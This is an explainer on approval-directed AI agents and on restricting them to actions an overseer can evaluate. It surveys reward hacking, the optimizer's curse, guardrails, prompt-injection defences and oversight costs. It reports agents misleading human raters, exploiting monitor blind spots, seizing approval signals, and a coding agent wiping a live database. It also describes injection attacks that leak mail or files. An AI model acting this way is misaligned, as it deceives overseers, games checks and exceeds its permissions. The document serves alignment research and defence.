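# Restricting approval-directed agents to actions an overseer can understand and evaluate

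## Why an approval-directed agent may need a smaller set of actions

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how a human overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which take whatever action they expect to bring about a chosen outcome. Actions are easier for the overseer to judge than outcomes. A person would have to think through everything in a whole future to rate it, but needs to know only roughly what the agent knows when it proposes an email or a command to rate that action.

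An approval-directed agent picks the action it predicts the overseer would rate highest. If it searches a very large set of actions, the one it picks may score well only because the prediction is wrong or because the overseer would misjudge it. Several proposals therefore shrink the set. Designers can list the allowed actions, exclude actions the overseer does not understand, limit the agent to actions a human might have taken, or have the overseer approve behaviour in pieces small enough to judge. All of these make the agent somewhat less capable, and how much they protect against bad choices depends on how the search goes wrong.

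### Hugh, Arthur and the decision rule

Christiano explains the design with a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \hat{V}(a)$$

Here $A$ is the candidate set, meaning the actions among which Arthur may choose at one decision, and $\hat{V}$ is the approval model, Arthur's learned prediction of Hugh's rating. Hugh is the overseer, a role that a person helped by AI systems can also fill. The version easiest to picture gives Arthur a question-answering system that can attach a probability to any English sentence. Arthur uses it to estimate how good Hugh would say action $a$ is, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a few hours' thought. It repeats this for every $a$ in $A$ and keeps the winner. (An action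 has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two sets a ceiling on what Arthur can do.)

An overseer who knows which option is best can still steer the agent badly, because Arthur maximises his expected rating and that depends on how Hugh spreads his ratings over the scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh gives a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, Arthur stays put, because driving still has an expected rating of 0.99.

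The rule does not limit what $A$ contains. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano encodes actions as binary strings of any length, so $A$ includes every email, program and motor command that a computer can represent. A program cannot loop through every action in that set, so a reinforcement learning algorithm searches it instead. The algorithm works by trial and error. It produces an output, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

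In Christiano's scheme, one learner proposes a string, and the system carries it out 99 times in 100. In the remaining cases, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores the proposer +1 or -1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and scores the challenger on whether the challenge was appropriate. Only scored cases count in training, so the proposer learns to choose as if every proposal will be scored. A step is whatever receives one score, which might be a keystroke, a command or a whole plan.

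The operator can get help judging the proposal by using any number of additional approval-directed agents to look for faults in it. This is the idea behind amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by letting it consult many copies of itself or of trained assistants. Developers can then train a stronger agent under the stronger overseer and repeat the process.

### Misprediction and misjudgement

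Write $V(a)$ for the rating Hugh would really give an action after considering it, and $U(a)$ for how good the action is by Hugh's own standards, given what Arthur knows. The error in Arthur's estimate then splits in two:

$$\hat{V}(a) - U(a) = \underbrace{\hat{V}(a) - V(a)}_{\text{misprediction}} + \underbrace{V(a) - U(a)}_{\text{misjudgement}}$$

In misprediction, the approval model wrongly predicts how Hugh would rate an action. It has learned from his ratings of ordinary actions and has to extrapolate to one unlike any of them. The model outputs 0.98 for an action that would appall Hugh, and because he reviews only a small share of what Arthur does, he may not get to correct the model before Arthur takes the action.

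In misjudgement, the model correctly predicts Hugh's rating, but the rating is mistaken. More data on Hugh's ratings does not fix this, and may make it worse, because a more accurate approval model makes it easier for the agent to find actions that fool him. Either way, the result is reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high rating for behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it.

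Christiano's *In defense of maximization* gives examples ranging from mundane to extreme. The top-rated action may be one that the search has optimised for Hugh, the overseer, to misunderstand, so that he expects impossibly good consequences. The most persuasive argument for an action may exploit human weaknesses instead of making an honest case. In the most extreme case, a proposed action could compromise Hugh's computer when he merely views it, and take control of the approval signal.

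This kind of persuasion has occurred in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots that is closely related to approval-direction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on an oracle that scored actual correctness. Training on the oracle increased correctness, but human evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training on the imperfect reward raised approval much more, and evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often. The paper concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the models to persuade people even when the models were wrong.

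An overseer can misjudge an agent's actions even when she is cleverer than the agent. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, gives an example in which an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution, which is good if it extends to a complete grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions she finds do not match the agent's fragment, so she cannot tell whether the fragment is good. Here the agent can show her the rest of the grid. In the entry's other, harder case, the agent must produce a picture of a cat with no hidden message in it. Finding a hidden message proves the picture bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Informed oversight is the problem of getting the overseer whatever the agent knows that bears on whether an action is good.

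Christiano does not think any of this sinks the design, and offers four reasons.

- Hugh approves actions and not outcomes. A system told to bring about the best-looking outcome can go wrong across the whole space of outcomes. An approval-directed one mainly has deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer to exploit.
- While he rates an action, Hugh can call on AI systems about as powerful as Arthur. They can point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two of them can argue for rival proposals in front of him.
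- Before he rates anything, Hugh can use slightly weaker systems to find holes in the approval process. This matters most for attacks that would do irreversible damage the moment they succeeded.
- Arthur's internal reasoning could itself be approval-directed. Hugh would not approve of a line of thought that searches for ways to trick him, even one that would end in a higher rating. The regress has to stop somewhere, and Christiano suggests it can stop at routines weaker than the overseer.

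On this basis, Christiano says he has no credible, concrete scenario in which the maximising is especially problematic, and he thinks the safeguards are plausibly enough. He also says he would be more comfortable with systems that do not use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

These reasons address the risk that Hugh misjudges an action better than the risk that Arthur mispredicts Hugh's rating. Assistants improve Hugh's ratings, but Arthur still has to predict those ratings for actions Hugh has never seen. Only the proposal about internal reasoning would stop Arthur from searching through strange actions, and it requires insight into a learned system's thinking that black-box training does not provide. The assistants are also approval-directed agents, with the same weaknesses. *Concrete approval-directed agents* partly concedes this by distinguishing attacks the overseer can recover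 from, such as a deception that another agent rebuts, from attacks that leave nobody able to rebut them. Testing and patching the process deals with the recoverable attacks. For the others, it would help to exclude the action from the candidate set in advance.

### How far the winner's rating overshoots

A large candidate set can cause harm even when it contains no strange actions. Suppose that every action in $A$ is equally good and that Hugh judges all of them correctly. Suppose also that the approval model's prediction for each action is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prediction is right on average, but the one Arthur picks is too high on average because he picks the largest.

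Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their figures for up to ten alternatives and gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is never underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the best option, and that error averages zero.

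For larger sets, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, which holds up to a hundred million draws. Together these give:

| Candidates | Expected error of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
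| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87σ |
| 100,000,000 | 5.69σ |

If every action deserves a rating of 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, the highest-rated action will get about 0.58 on average when there are ten actions and about 0.74 when there are a million.

The table gives only limited support for the idea that fewer actions are safer. The error grows slowly with the number of actions, so a designer who discards 99.9% of a million candidates removes only a third of it. The error also does no harm in this example. All the actions are equally good, so Hugh is disappointed but no worse off than if Arthur had chosen differently.

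Arthur is more likely to pass over the best action when it has more actions to choose from. Suppose we add a familiar action that the approval model predicts perfectly and that is truly better than the others by $2\sigma$. If there are ten other actions with noisy predictions, Arthur chooses a worse one about 21% of the time. With a hundred, it does so about 90% of the time, and with a thousand, almost always. Each additional noisy prediction makes it more likely that the model overestimates at least one action by more than $2\sigma$.

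The slow growth is also less reassuring for binary strings than for lists, because the number of strings doubles with each extra bit. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ as an upper bound on the expected maximum of $n$ independent errors, along with more exact methods. By this arithmetic, choosing among strings of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, would overestimate the winner's approval by about $37\sigma$. An approval model's errors on near-identical strings are far from independent, so this figure should not be taken literally, but it gives a rough sense of how much room there is for error.

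### Which actions, as well as how many

Dependence between errors can help or hurt. If Hugh overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking does not change and Arthur chooses as well as before. Smith and Winkler make the same point with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is overestimated on average. This average overestimate disappears if the errors always move together.

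The harmful rating errors are those tied to a particular kind of action. Suppose Hugh overrates any proposal that comes with a confident technical explanation. Rating the proposal again would not average out this error, as it might with random noise, and a search for high ratings will favor such proposals. A set of a million candidates that contains no such proposal may therefore be safer than a set of ten that contains one.

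Unequal error is enough to turn a helpful search into a harmful one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. That is the approval-directed rule with a candidate set of size $N$. Say that right answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, extra candidates help at first and then hurt, and in the limit the system always returns a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

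$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means for right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover comes near 260 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, the crossover comes near 7. For an approval-directed agent, the high-variance group would be the unfamiliar actions, where the approval model has the least information. Removing those actions helps far more than removing the same number at random.

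*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller proposed between 1 and 75 short movements at a time, and a scorer with deliberately planted errors picked one. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from just above zero to just below it.

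In the same experiments, a larger set of candidates still helped slightly on average. Over all 60 task cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, even with the faulty scorers. A perfect scorer would have raised it to 49.8%, so the actual gain was about half of what was possible. The losses occurred on particular tasks.

Errors can also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes extreme errors rare but much more common than a bell curve implies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a rating that is the sum of true value and an independent error, and keeps only the cases rated above some threshold. If the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of these cases rises without bound as the threshold rises. If the error's tails are sufficiently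 heavier than those of true value, the expected true value falls back to what it was without selection, because an extremely high rating is then almost certainly the result of an extremely large error.

It is unclear which case applies to real approval models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Both looked mostly light-tailed, but the team doubted that errors are independent of true value in practice. Hugh's ratings cannot exceed 1, so they cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent is a few actions that get the top rating regardless of their true value, such as seizing the approval signal.

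The winner's error has a standard correction that doesn't require a smaller set of candidates. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving more weight to more reliable estimates, and choosing based on the results. If Arthur's predictions were properly calibrated in this way for every action, the winner's predicted rating would match Hugh's real rating on average, however many candidates there were. But Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, and there is no good answer for an action unlike anything Hugh has rated. Even proper calibration to Hugh's ratings would not correct his misjudgements.

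### Where a restriction can act

Suppose Arthur handles Hugh's correspondence. The crudest way to narrow Arthur's choices is to write out a list of allowed actions: archive the message, forward it to the accountant, or ask Hugh. The list is short enough for Hugh to review each action beforehand.

Designers who want Arthur to write real replies can leave the set of actions large and test each proposal, for instance by discarding any draft Hugh could not follow. A test that relies on the scorer's own predictions repeats the scorer's mistakes. When Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that one faulty scorer predicted to be unsafe, the robot still made an unsafe movement at 95 decisions with 5 candidate movements and at 161 with 75. A separate judge may also be unreliable. Christiano once recommended running outputs past a slightly less intelligent filtering algorithm, but withdrew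 the idea in *Concrete approval-directed agents* because the stronger algorithms might implicitly communicate with the filter.

Another option is to control where proposals come from. A model of what a human secretary would write could produce the drafts, and the approval model would only choose among them. Strange letters would still be possible, but the drafts would rarely include them.

Designers can separately choose how much each action covers. Hugh might approve one sentence at a time, a whole letter, or a plan for a month of negotiation, and he will judge some of these much better than others. Finally, designers can restrict the output format, for example by having Arthur fill in a date on a standard form instead of writing free text. Without such a restriction, even a short list of permitted actions can leave a large candidate set. If one of three permitted actions is "ask Hugh" and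 Arthur composes the question, the set contains every question Arthur could write.

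## Choosing from a fixed list of actions

Suppose the designers give Arthur a list of 50 actions for handling Hugh's correspondence and no way to do anything else. They also sort the situations Arthur may face into 200 kinds, such as "invoice from a known supplier" or "complaint from a customer". Hugh rates every action for every kind of situation, which takes 50 × 200 = 10,000 ratings. At a minute each, that is about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks.

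When a message arrives, Arthur decides which kind of situation it is in and takes the action with the highest rating for that kind:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(a, k(s)), \qquad |A| = 50$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $k(s)$ is its kind, and $V$ is the rating Hugh actually gave. No approval model has to extrapolate from ordinary actions to strange ones, because Hugh has already rated every action Arthur can take.

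A table of this size is also easy to check. Arthur always takes the top-rated action for each kind of situation, so a colleague who reviews those 200 entries has reviewed every choice Arthur will make. Random errors in the ratings are easy to reduce too. With 50 equally good actions, the top-rated action's rating is too high by about 2.25σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rating error. If four people rate each entry independently and Hugh averages their ratings, this average error halves.

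*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping human control, and could write at least one message that would lead to its escape. The paper's "low-bandwidth oracle" has to pick its answer from a list $L$ that the designers believe contains no such message. In the extreme case, $L$ contains only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

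Such an oracle can still be useful. If $L$ is a list of companies, the oracle's owners can ask which company's shares will do best over the next week and reward the oracle according to how its choice ranks. The oracle's goals matter much less than usual, because the answer that would best serve them is not on the list.

Some current software uses the same restriction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "action-selector" agent, in which a language model translates a user's request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results. A customer-service version might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. This design makes the agent immune to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. However,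 whoever writes the list has to do most of the work.

Fixed lists suit tasks where people know which actions are risky and only a few routes lead to any given outcome. An agent that manages the load in a data centre, for example, can choose freely within a range of safe settings. General computer work is much harder to restrict this way. An agent that cannot permanently delete a file can often destroy its contents by overwriting it.

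### When the same action means something else

The table has to cover kinds of situation because few actions are good or bad in themselves. Developers routinely run database migrations on test copies, for example. *Authorization you build*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from UT Austin, describes how a coding agent on the Replit platform ran one on a live database during a code freeze in July 2025. The agent erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, which the owners later restored.

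Language-model agents usually act through tool calls, which name a program and supply values for its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email tool, which is harmless when the user asks the agent to send Alice an update. When the task is to summarise unread mail, one of the messages may contain instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent could use the same tool to leak it. A single list that allows the tools needed for every task would include the email tool, so it would not prevent this leak.

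Distinguishing situations in more detail soon takes more ratings than people can supply. Eight yes-or-no facts about a message distinguish 256 kinds of situation. Twenty distinguish about a million, and the table then needs 52 million ratings, or more than 400 years of full-time work. If the designers stay with 200 kinds, some will mix situations that call for different actions. For example, a genuine invoice and a good forgery may share a row. Arthur can also put a message in the wrong row and so do the wrong thing even if all of Hugh's ratings are correct.

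One response is to remove the bad actions in each situation and let the agent choose among the rest. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of action pruning in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, a program blocks the action, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a large negative reward. A related method, action masking, sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses.

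Abel and colleagues also worked out how to prune without losing the best action. Suppose that a person's estimate of an action's long-run value is never wrong by more than $\beta$. The program then keeps every action whose estimate lies within $2\beta$ of the highest:

$$H(s) = \{a : Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta\}$$

Here $Q_H(s,a)$ is the person's estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$. The best action is always kept, because its estimate can be at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's at most $\beta$ too high. By the same reasoning, no action that is kept is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best. If Hugh's ratings measured long-run value and were always within 0.05 of the true value, Arthur could discard every action rated more than 0.10 below the highest-rated one, and it would never take an action more than 0.20 worse than the best available.

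This guarantee holds only if the error in every cell of the table is bounded. One badly overrated action invalidates the guarantee, and a restricted set should guard against such actions. The guarantee also covers only one action at a time and assumes that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. An agent that loses $4\beta$ at each of ten steps can lose $40\beta$ in total.

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two small simulations, with a program standing in for the human. In Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, they added a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast. An agent without pruning learned to avoid high speeds within about 400,000 actions, but by then its total score was about five times worse than that of an agent that the program had blocked from speeding. In a game about driving a taxi, the program stopped the agent from dropping a passenger anywhere except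 at the destination, which helped two standard learning algorithms improve faster.

In games like these, the program can store forbidden actions in a table or check a simple rule. For environments with too many states to list, the paper proposed training a classifier on the human's decisions and letting it take over from the human. In 2017, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with a human overseer on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. An Atari controller offers at most 18 actions, but whether an action was catastrophic depended on what was on the screen.

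A human watched each game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training. The team defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them.

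Blocking worked less well in Road Runner, where a catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents can score more in this game by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. The first classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier presumably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

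The Road Runner result is an example of misprediction in a system with very few actions. Through trial and error, the agent found the states where the classifier was wrong.

Better-behaved agents also make this kind of oversight more expensive. Saunders and colleagues calculate the human's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days.

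Current systems often use a language model, called a guardrail, as the classifier that checks each proposed action before it runs. The guardrail in *ToolSafe* (2026) takes in the user's request, the history and the proposed tool call. It predicts whether the request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an outside attack, then rates the call's safety. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the proposed action with one alternative and carries out whichever has the higher predicted value. This resembles an approval-directed agent choosing between two actions, except that the values come from learned outcomes instead of an overseer's ratings.

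Guardrails still have trouble with actions that are safe in one state and unsafe in another. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) takes ordinary desktop tasks that an agent could already complete and changes the computer's state so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history the agent should keep. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of all actions correctly, including every action from the unmodified tasks, but no guardrail got more than 57% right on actions from the modified tasks.

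They also ran an agent through 45 modified tasks. It finished 17 of them unsafely when it worked alone and 15 when the best guardrail checked each action. It finished 28 safely in both cases, because the guardrail led the agent to finish one more task safely but stopped it from finishing another that it would have completed safely alone.

A correct judgement can go out of date before the agent acts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a queued message whose recipient's contact details change before the message is sent. The UT Austin slides recommend that an approval cover one exact effect in one exact state. For example, a person approves opening a particular make-up quiz to a particular student at a set time, provided the student has not yet attempted it. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes, and the program checks the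 conditions again just before it acts.

### Actions with blanks to fill in

Unlike "archive this message", which is one action, "forward this message to ___" is a different action for each address. Suppose one of Arthur's 50 entries is a bank transfer to any of 20 suppliers, for any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,000. That entry alone contains 20,000 actions, twice as many as there are ratings in Hugh's table. If Hugh rates "pay a supplier" as a single action, he is rating whichever payment he imagines.

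*ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar example, a tool that sends money to a recipient. If a conventional list allows the tool, the model can fill in any recipient. *ToolFence* therefore restricts each argument separately. Some must match preset values, some must come from a named field in an earlier tool's output, and the agent may choose the rest freely only if they carry no authority. *ToolFence* also limits how many times the agent may make each call.

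*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) applies the same distinction to the parts of an email. Text from a web page may appear in the body of a message, but it should not determine who receives the message. A rule that covers the whole tool call has to allow both or forbid both. The paper's system, PACT, tracks where each argument came from and checks whether that source is acceptable for the argument's purpose.

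Other systems let designers write such rules directly. *Agentao* (2026) allows a call, asks the user or refuses, depending on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy. *Tool Approval*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, shows how to send an agent's mouse clicks and key combinations to a human while approving its other computer actions automatically. Inspect first checks that a call's arguments have the right form. An approver can then approve the call, modify it, reject it, pass it to the next approver or stop the run.

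Checking the form of a call does little to show whether the call is wise. "Pay 900 to account 4417" has the right form even if account 4417 belongs to a thief. Checking only command names has the same problem. UK AISI's example of an allow list for the command line permits `ls`, `echo` and `cat`, which list files, print text and display a file's contents. If a system checked only the names, an agent could use `cat` to read a private key or redirect the output of `echo` to overwrite a file that somebody needs.

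The *Progent* system uses tighter rules that refer to a tool's name and its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. In the paper's main example, the agent has to post a summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. When the agent learns that the user's name there is "alice", a new rule limits messages to that recipient. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each change permits anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and all others need approval.

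On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, this reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval.

These tests measure resistance to outsiders and do not involve an agent whose own search favours actions its overseer overrates. Some of the protection should carry over, because a rule that forbids a payment will block it whether an outsider or the agent initiated it. But an agent that searches for high approval can concentrate on actions the rules still allow. Shi and colleagues' Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any message, and a text field like that can hold more possible actions than all the other entries on the list combined.

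### Approved actions in combination

An agent that chooses ten times from a list of 50 actions can produce $50^{10}$ sequences, or about $10^{17}$. Hugh rated 10,000 combinations of action and situation, but none of these sequences. Rating them all at one per second would take him about three billion years.

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that may use only `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. A prompt injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *Mind the GAP* (2026), whose own rules apply to each call in isolation, cites earlier work in which sequences of individually benign calls succeeded as attacks more than 90% of the time.

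Armstrong and O'Rourke identified the same weakness in their oracle. Suppose its owners trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Each half would come from a safe list, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call $L$, but the combined message would come from $L \times L$, which might contain dangerous messages.

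The proposed remedy is for the owners to check the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before consulting the second. A single oracle that answers several questions should likewise maximize only its reward for the current question. If its reward also depends on later answers, it has an incentive to give a series of harmless-looking answers that add up to something dangerous. This remedy works only when the owners can verify each part separately, which they can't do if the first 5 bits mean nothing without the other 5.

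An approval-directed agent that maximises only Hugh's rating of the current action has no such reason to plan a harmful sequence. It may still carry one out by accident, since Hugh rated each action on its own. An outsider can also supply the plan through instructions, as with the file assistant.

Designers can also write rules about sequences of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks whole or partial tool calls against rules about order while the model is still writing them. *MENTOR* (2026) applies action masking to language models. It identifies which calls are unsafe at each stage of a task, and one version prevents the model from producing the words of those calls. Because tasks and tool outputs are in ordinary language, a second language model has to translate them into the formal events used in the rules, and translation errors can let the wrong call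 through.

*LeanGuard* (2026) checks every call against both the current state and the history so far. In tests with five language models on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. Telling the guarded agents which rule they had broken kept their success rate about the same.

A result of zero forbidden calls shows that the checker works, but not that the agent avoided harmful sequences nobody thought to forbid. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested 20 scenarios, some with actions that were plausible alone but unsafe together, and concluded that a system needs explicit reasoning about combinations as well as accurate descriptions of its tools. Zhou and Zhang note that history-based checks enforce links between calls only when the monitor observes those calls.

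Including the history in Hugh's table would address the problem in principle, since he could then rate "move this file" differently after a search for passwords. But this would make the table too large again. With 50 actions, there are 2,500 possible histories after two steps and 125,000 after three.

### Steering between acceptable options

Even if every action on the list is acceptable, whoever chooses among them has some influence over what happens. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a powerful but untrustworthy system that produces very good answers but may also choose them for some other purpose. Suppose Hugh rates two file-sharing services on the list equally, and Arthur knows that one of them has poor security. Arthur could choose that one and still have Hugh's approval.

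A choice between two options conveys one bit. Ten such choices select one of 1,024 possible histories, and 20 select one of about a million. Suppose that some bad outcome would have probability $p$ if a coin toss settled every choice. An agent that makes $k$ of these choices itself can raise the probability to at most

$$\min(1,\; 2^k p)$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 10 choices can raise it to about one in a thousand, and 20 can make the outcome certain. An agent reaches these upper limits only if its choices control the outcome and it can foresee their effects.

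A single answer can influence the outcome it predicts, even if every option on the list is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking an oracle which share will rise if investors will buy whatever it names, because the oracle's choice then helps decide which prediction comes true. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

Designers can remove much of this freedom with little sacrifice. An agent that has to take the top-rated entry has a choice only when ratings tie, and a coin toss can settle ties. The agent regains freedom if designers let it pick any action rated above a threshold, which they may want to do because Hugh's ratings are too coarse to identify the best one. It also regains freedom if it classifies situations itself. If Arthur decides whether a message counts as a complaint or a routine question, it decides which row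 of the table applies, and therefore which action has the top rating.

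## Rejecting actions the overseer does not understand

A fixed list works only when Hugh can rate every action in advance. If Arthur writes letters or code, Hugh has to judge each proposal as Arthur makes it, and one simple rule is to give a low rating to anything he doesn't understand. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand why it should work.

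If Hugh refuses, his rating becomes

$$V'(a) = \begin{cases} V(a) & \text{if Hugh understands why } a \text{ is good} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule leaves the candidate set as large as before but removes any reward for choosing an action Hugh does not understand. Arthur still has to predict $V'$, which for an unfamiliar action means predicting both whether Hugh would understand it and how he would rate it, so the rule alone does not prevent mispredictions. If Hugh also reviews each proposal before Arthur carries it out, he can stop the ones whose ratings Arthur got wrong. He will still misjudge some of the rest, and how many depends on what he counts as understanding.

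### What it means to understand an action

Christiano discussed this online with Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment. One of their examples was an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the system's boundary, but a string of bits can look harmless and still do a lot of damage. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale was unclear. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

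Christiano replied that the rule would reject good actions that work for reasons nobody can find. Dai had meant only that the overseer must see that the action had good results, not that it must be able to state why. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, because an overseer who accepts "it worked" as a reason no longer checks for things only the agent knows. For example, if the overseer rewards the agent whenever there is no sign of an attack, the agent can earn the reward by disabling the alarms.

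He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" has a clear meaning. Every action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that he doesn't, and he can't rule out consequences he has never thought of. Say Arthur wants to email a supplier to accept a quoted price. Hugh understands the email, but he doesn't know whether the supplier will read it as a commitment for the whole year or mention the price to a competitor. Hugh would have to reject every email if understanding an action meant knowing all its consequences, and he would accept almost anything if it meant knowing some of them.

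Dai then suggested that the overseer could instead ask, "If I had come up with this action myself, how much would I approve of it?" Some approved actions would have bad consequences that the overseer did not foresee, but the same is true of the overseer's own decisions.

Christiano rejected the comparison. He argued that a person who devises a sophisticated plan usually knows why it works, because those reasons led to the plan, whereas a powerful search can arrive at a plan simply because it is rated highly. He made exceptions for people who find a great plan by luck and people who run a powerful search themselves, and he considers such searches frightening whoever runs them.

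The source of a plan can matter a lot, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful in a way that makes it look better than any honest plan. A person who thinks of five plans and picks the best-looking one has about a 0.5% chance of picking a harmful one. A search through 10,000 plans is almost certain to pick one. Hugh's judgement is equally good in both cases, so the size of the search should worry him most, and he ignores it if he imagines that he came up with the winning plan himself.

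Christiano conceded that overseers sometimes have to reason that "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past", because an overseer who never does so gives up too much. But this reasoning brings the danger back, even if the overseer rates every action before seeing its results. Dai pointed out that people can fool themselves in the same way. Someone with an unreliable attack detector might try several defences until the detector reports no attacks, then keep using the last one without realising that it only makes the detector miss them.

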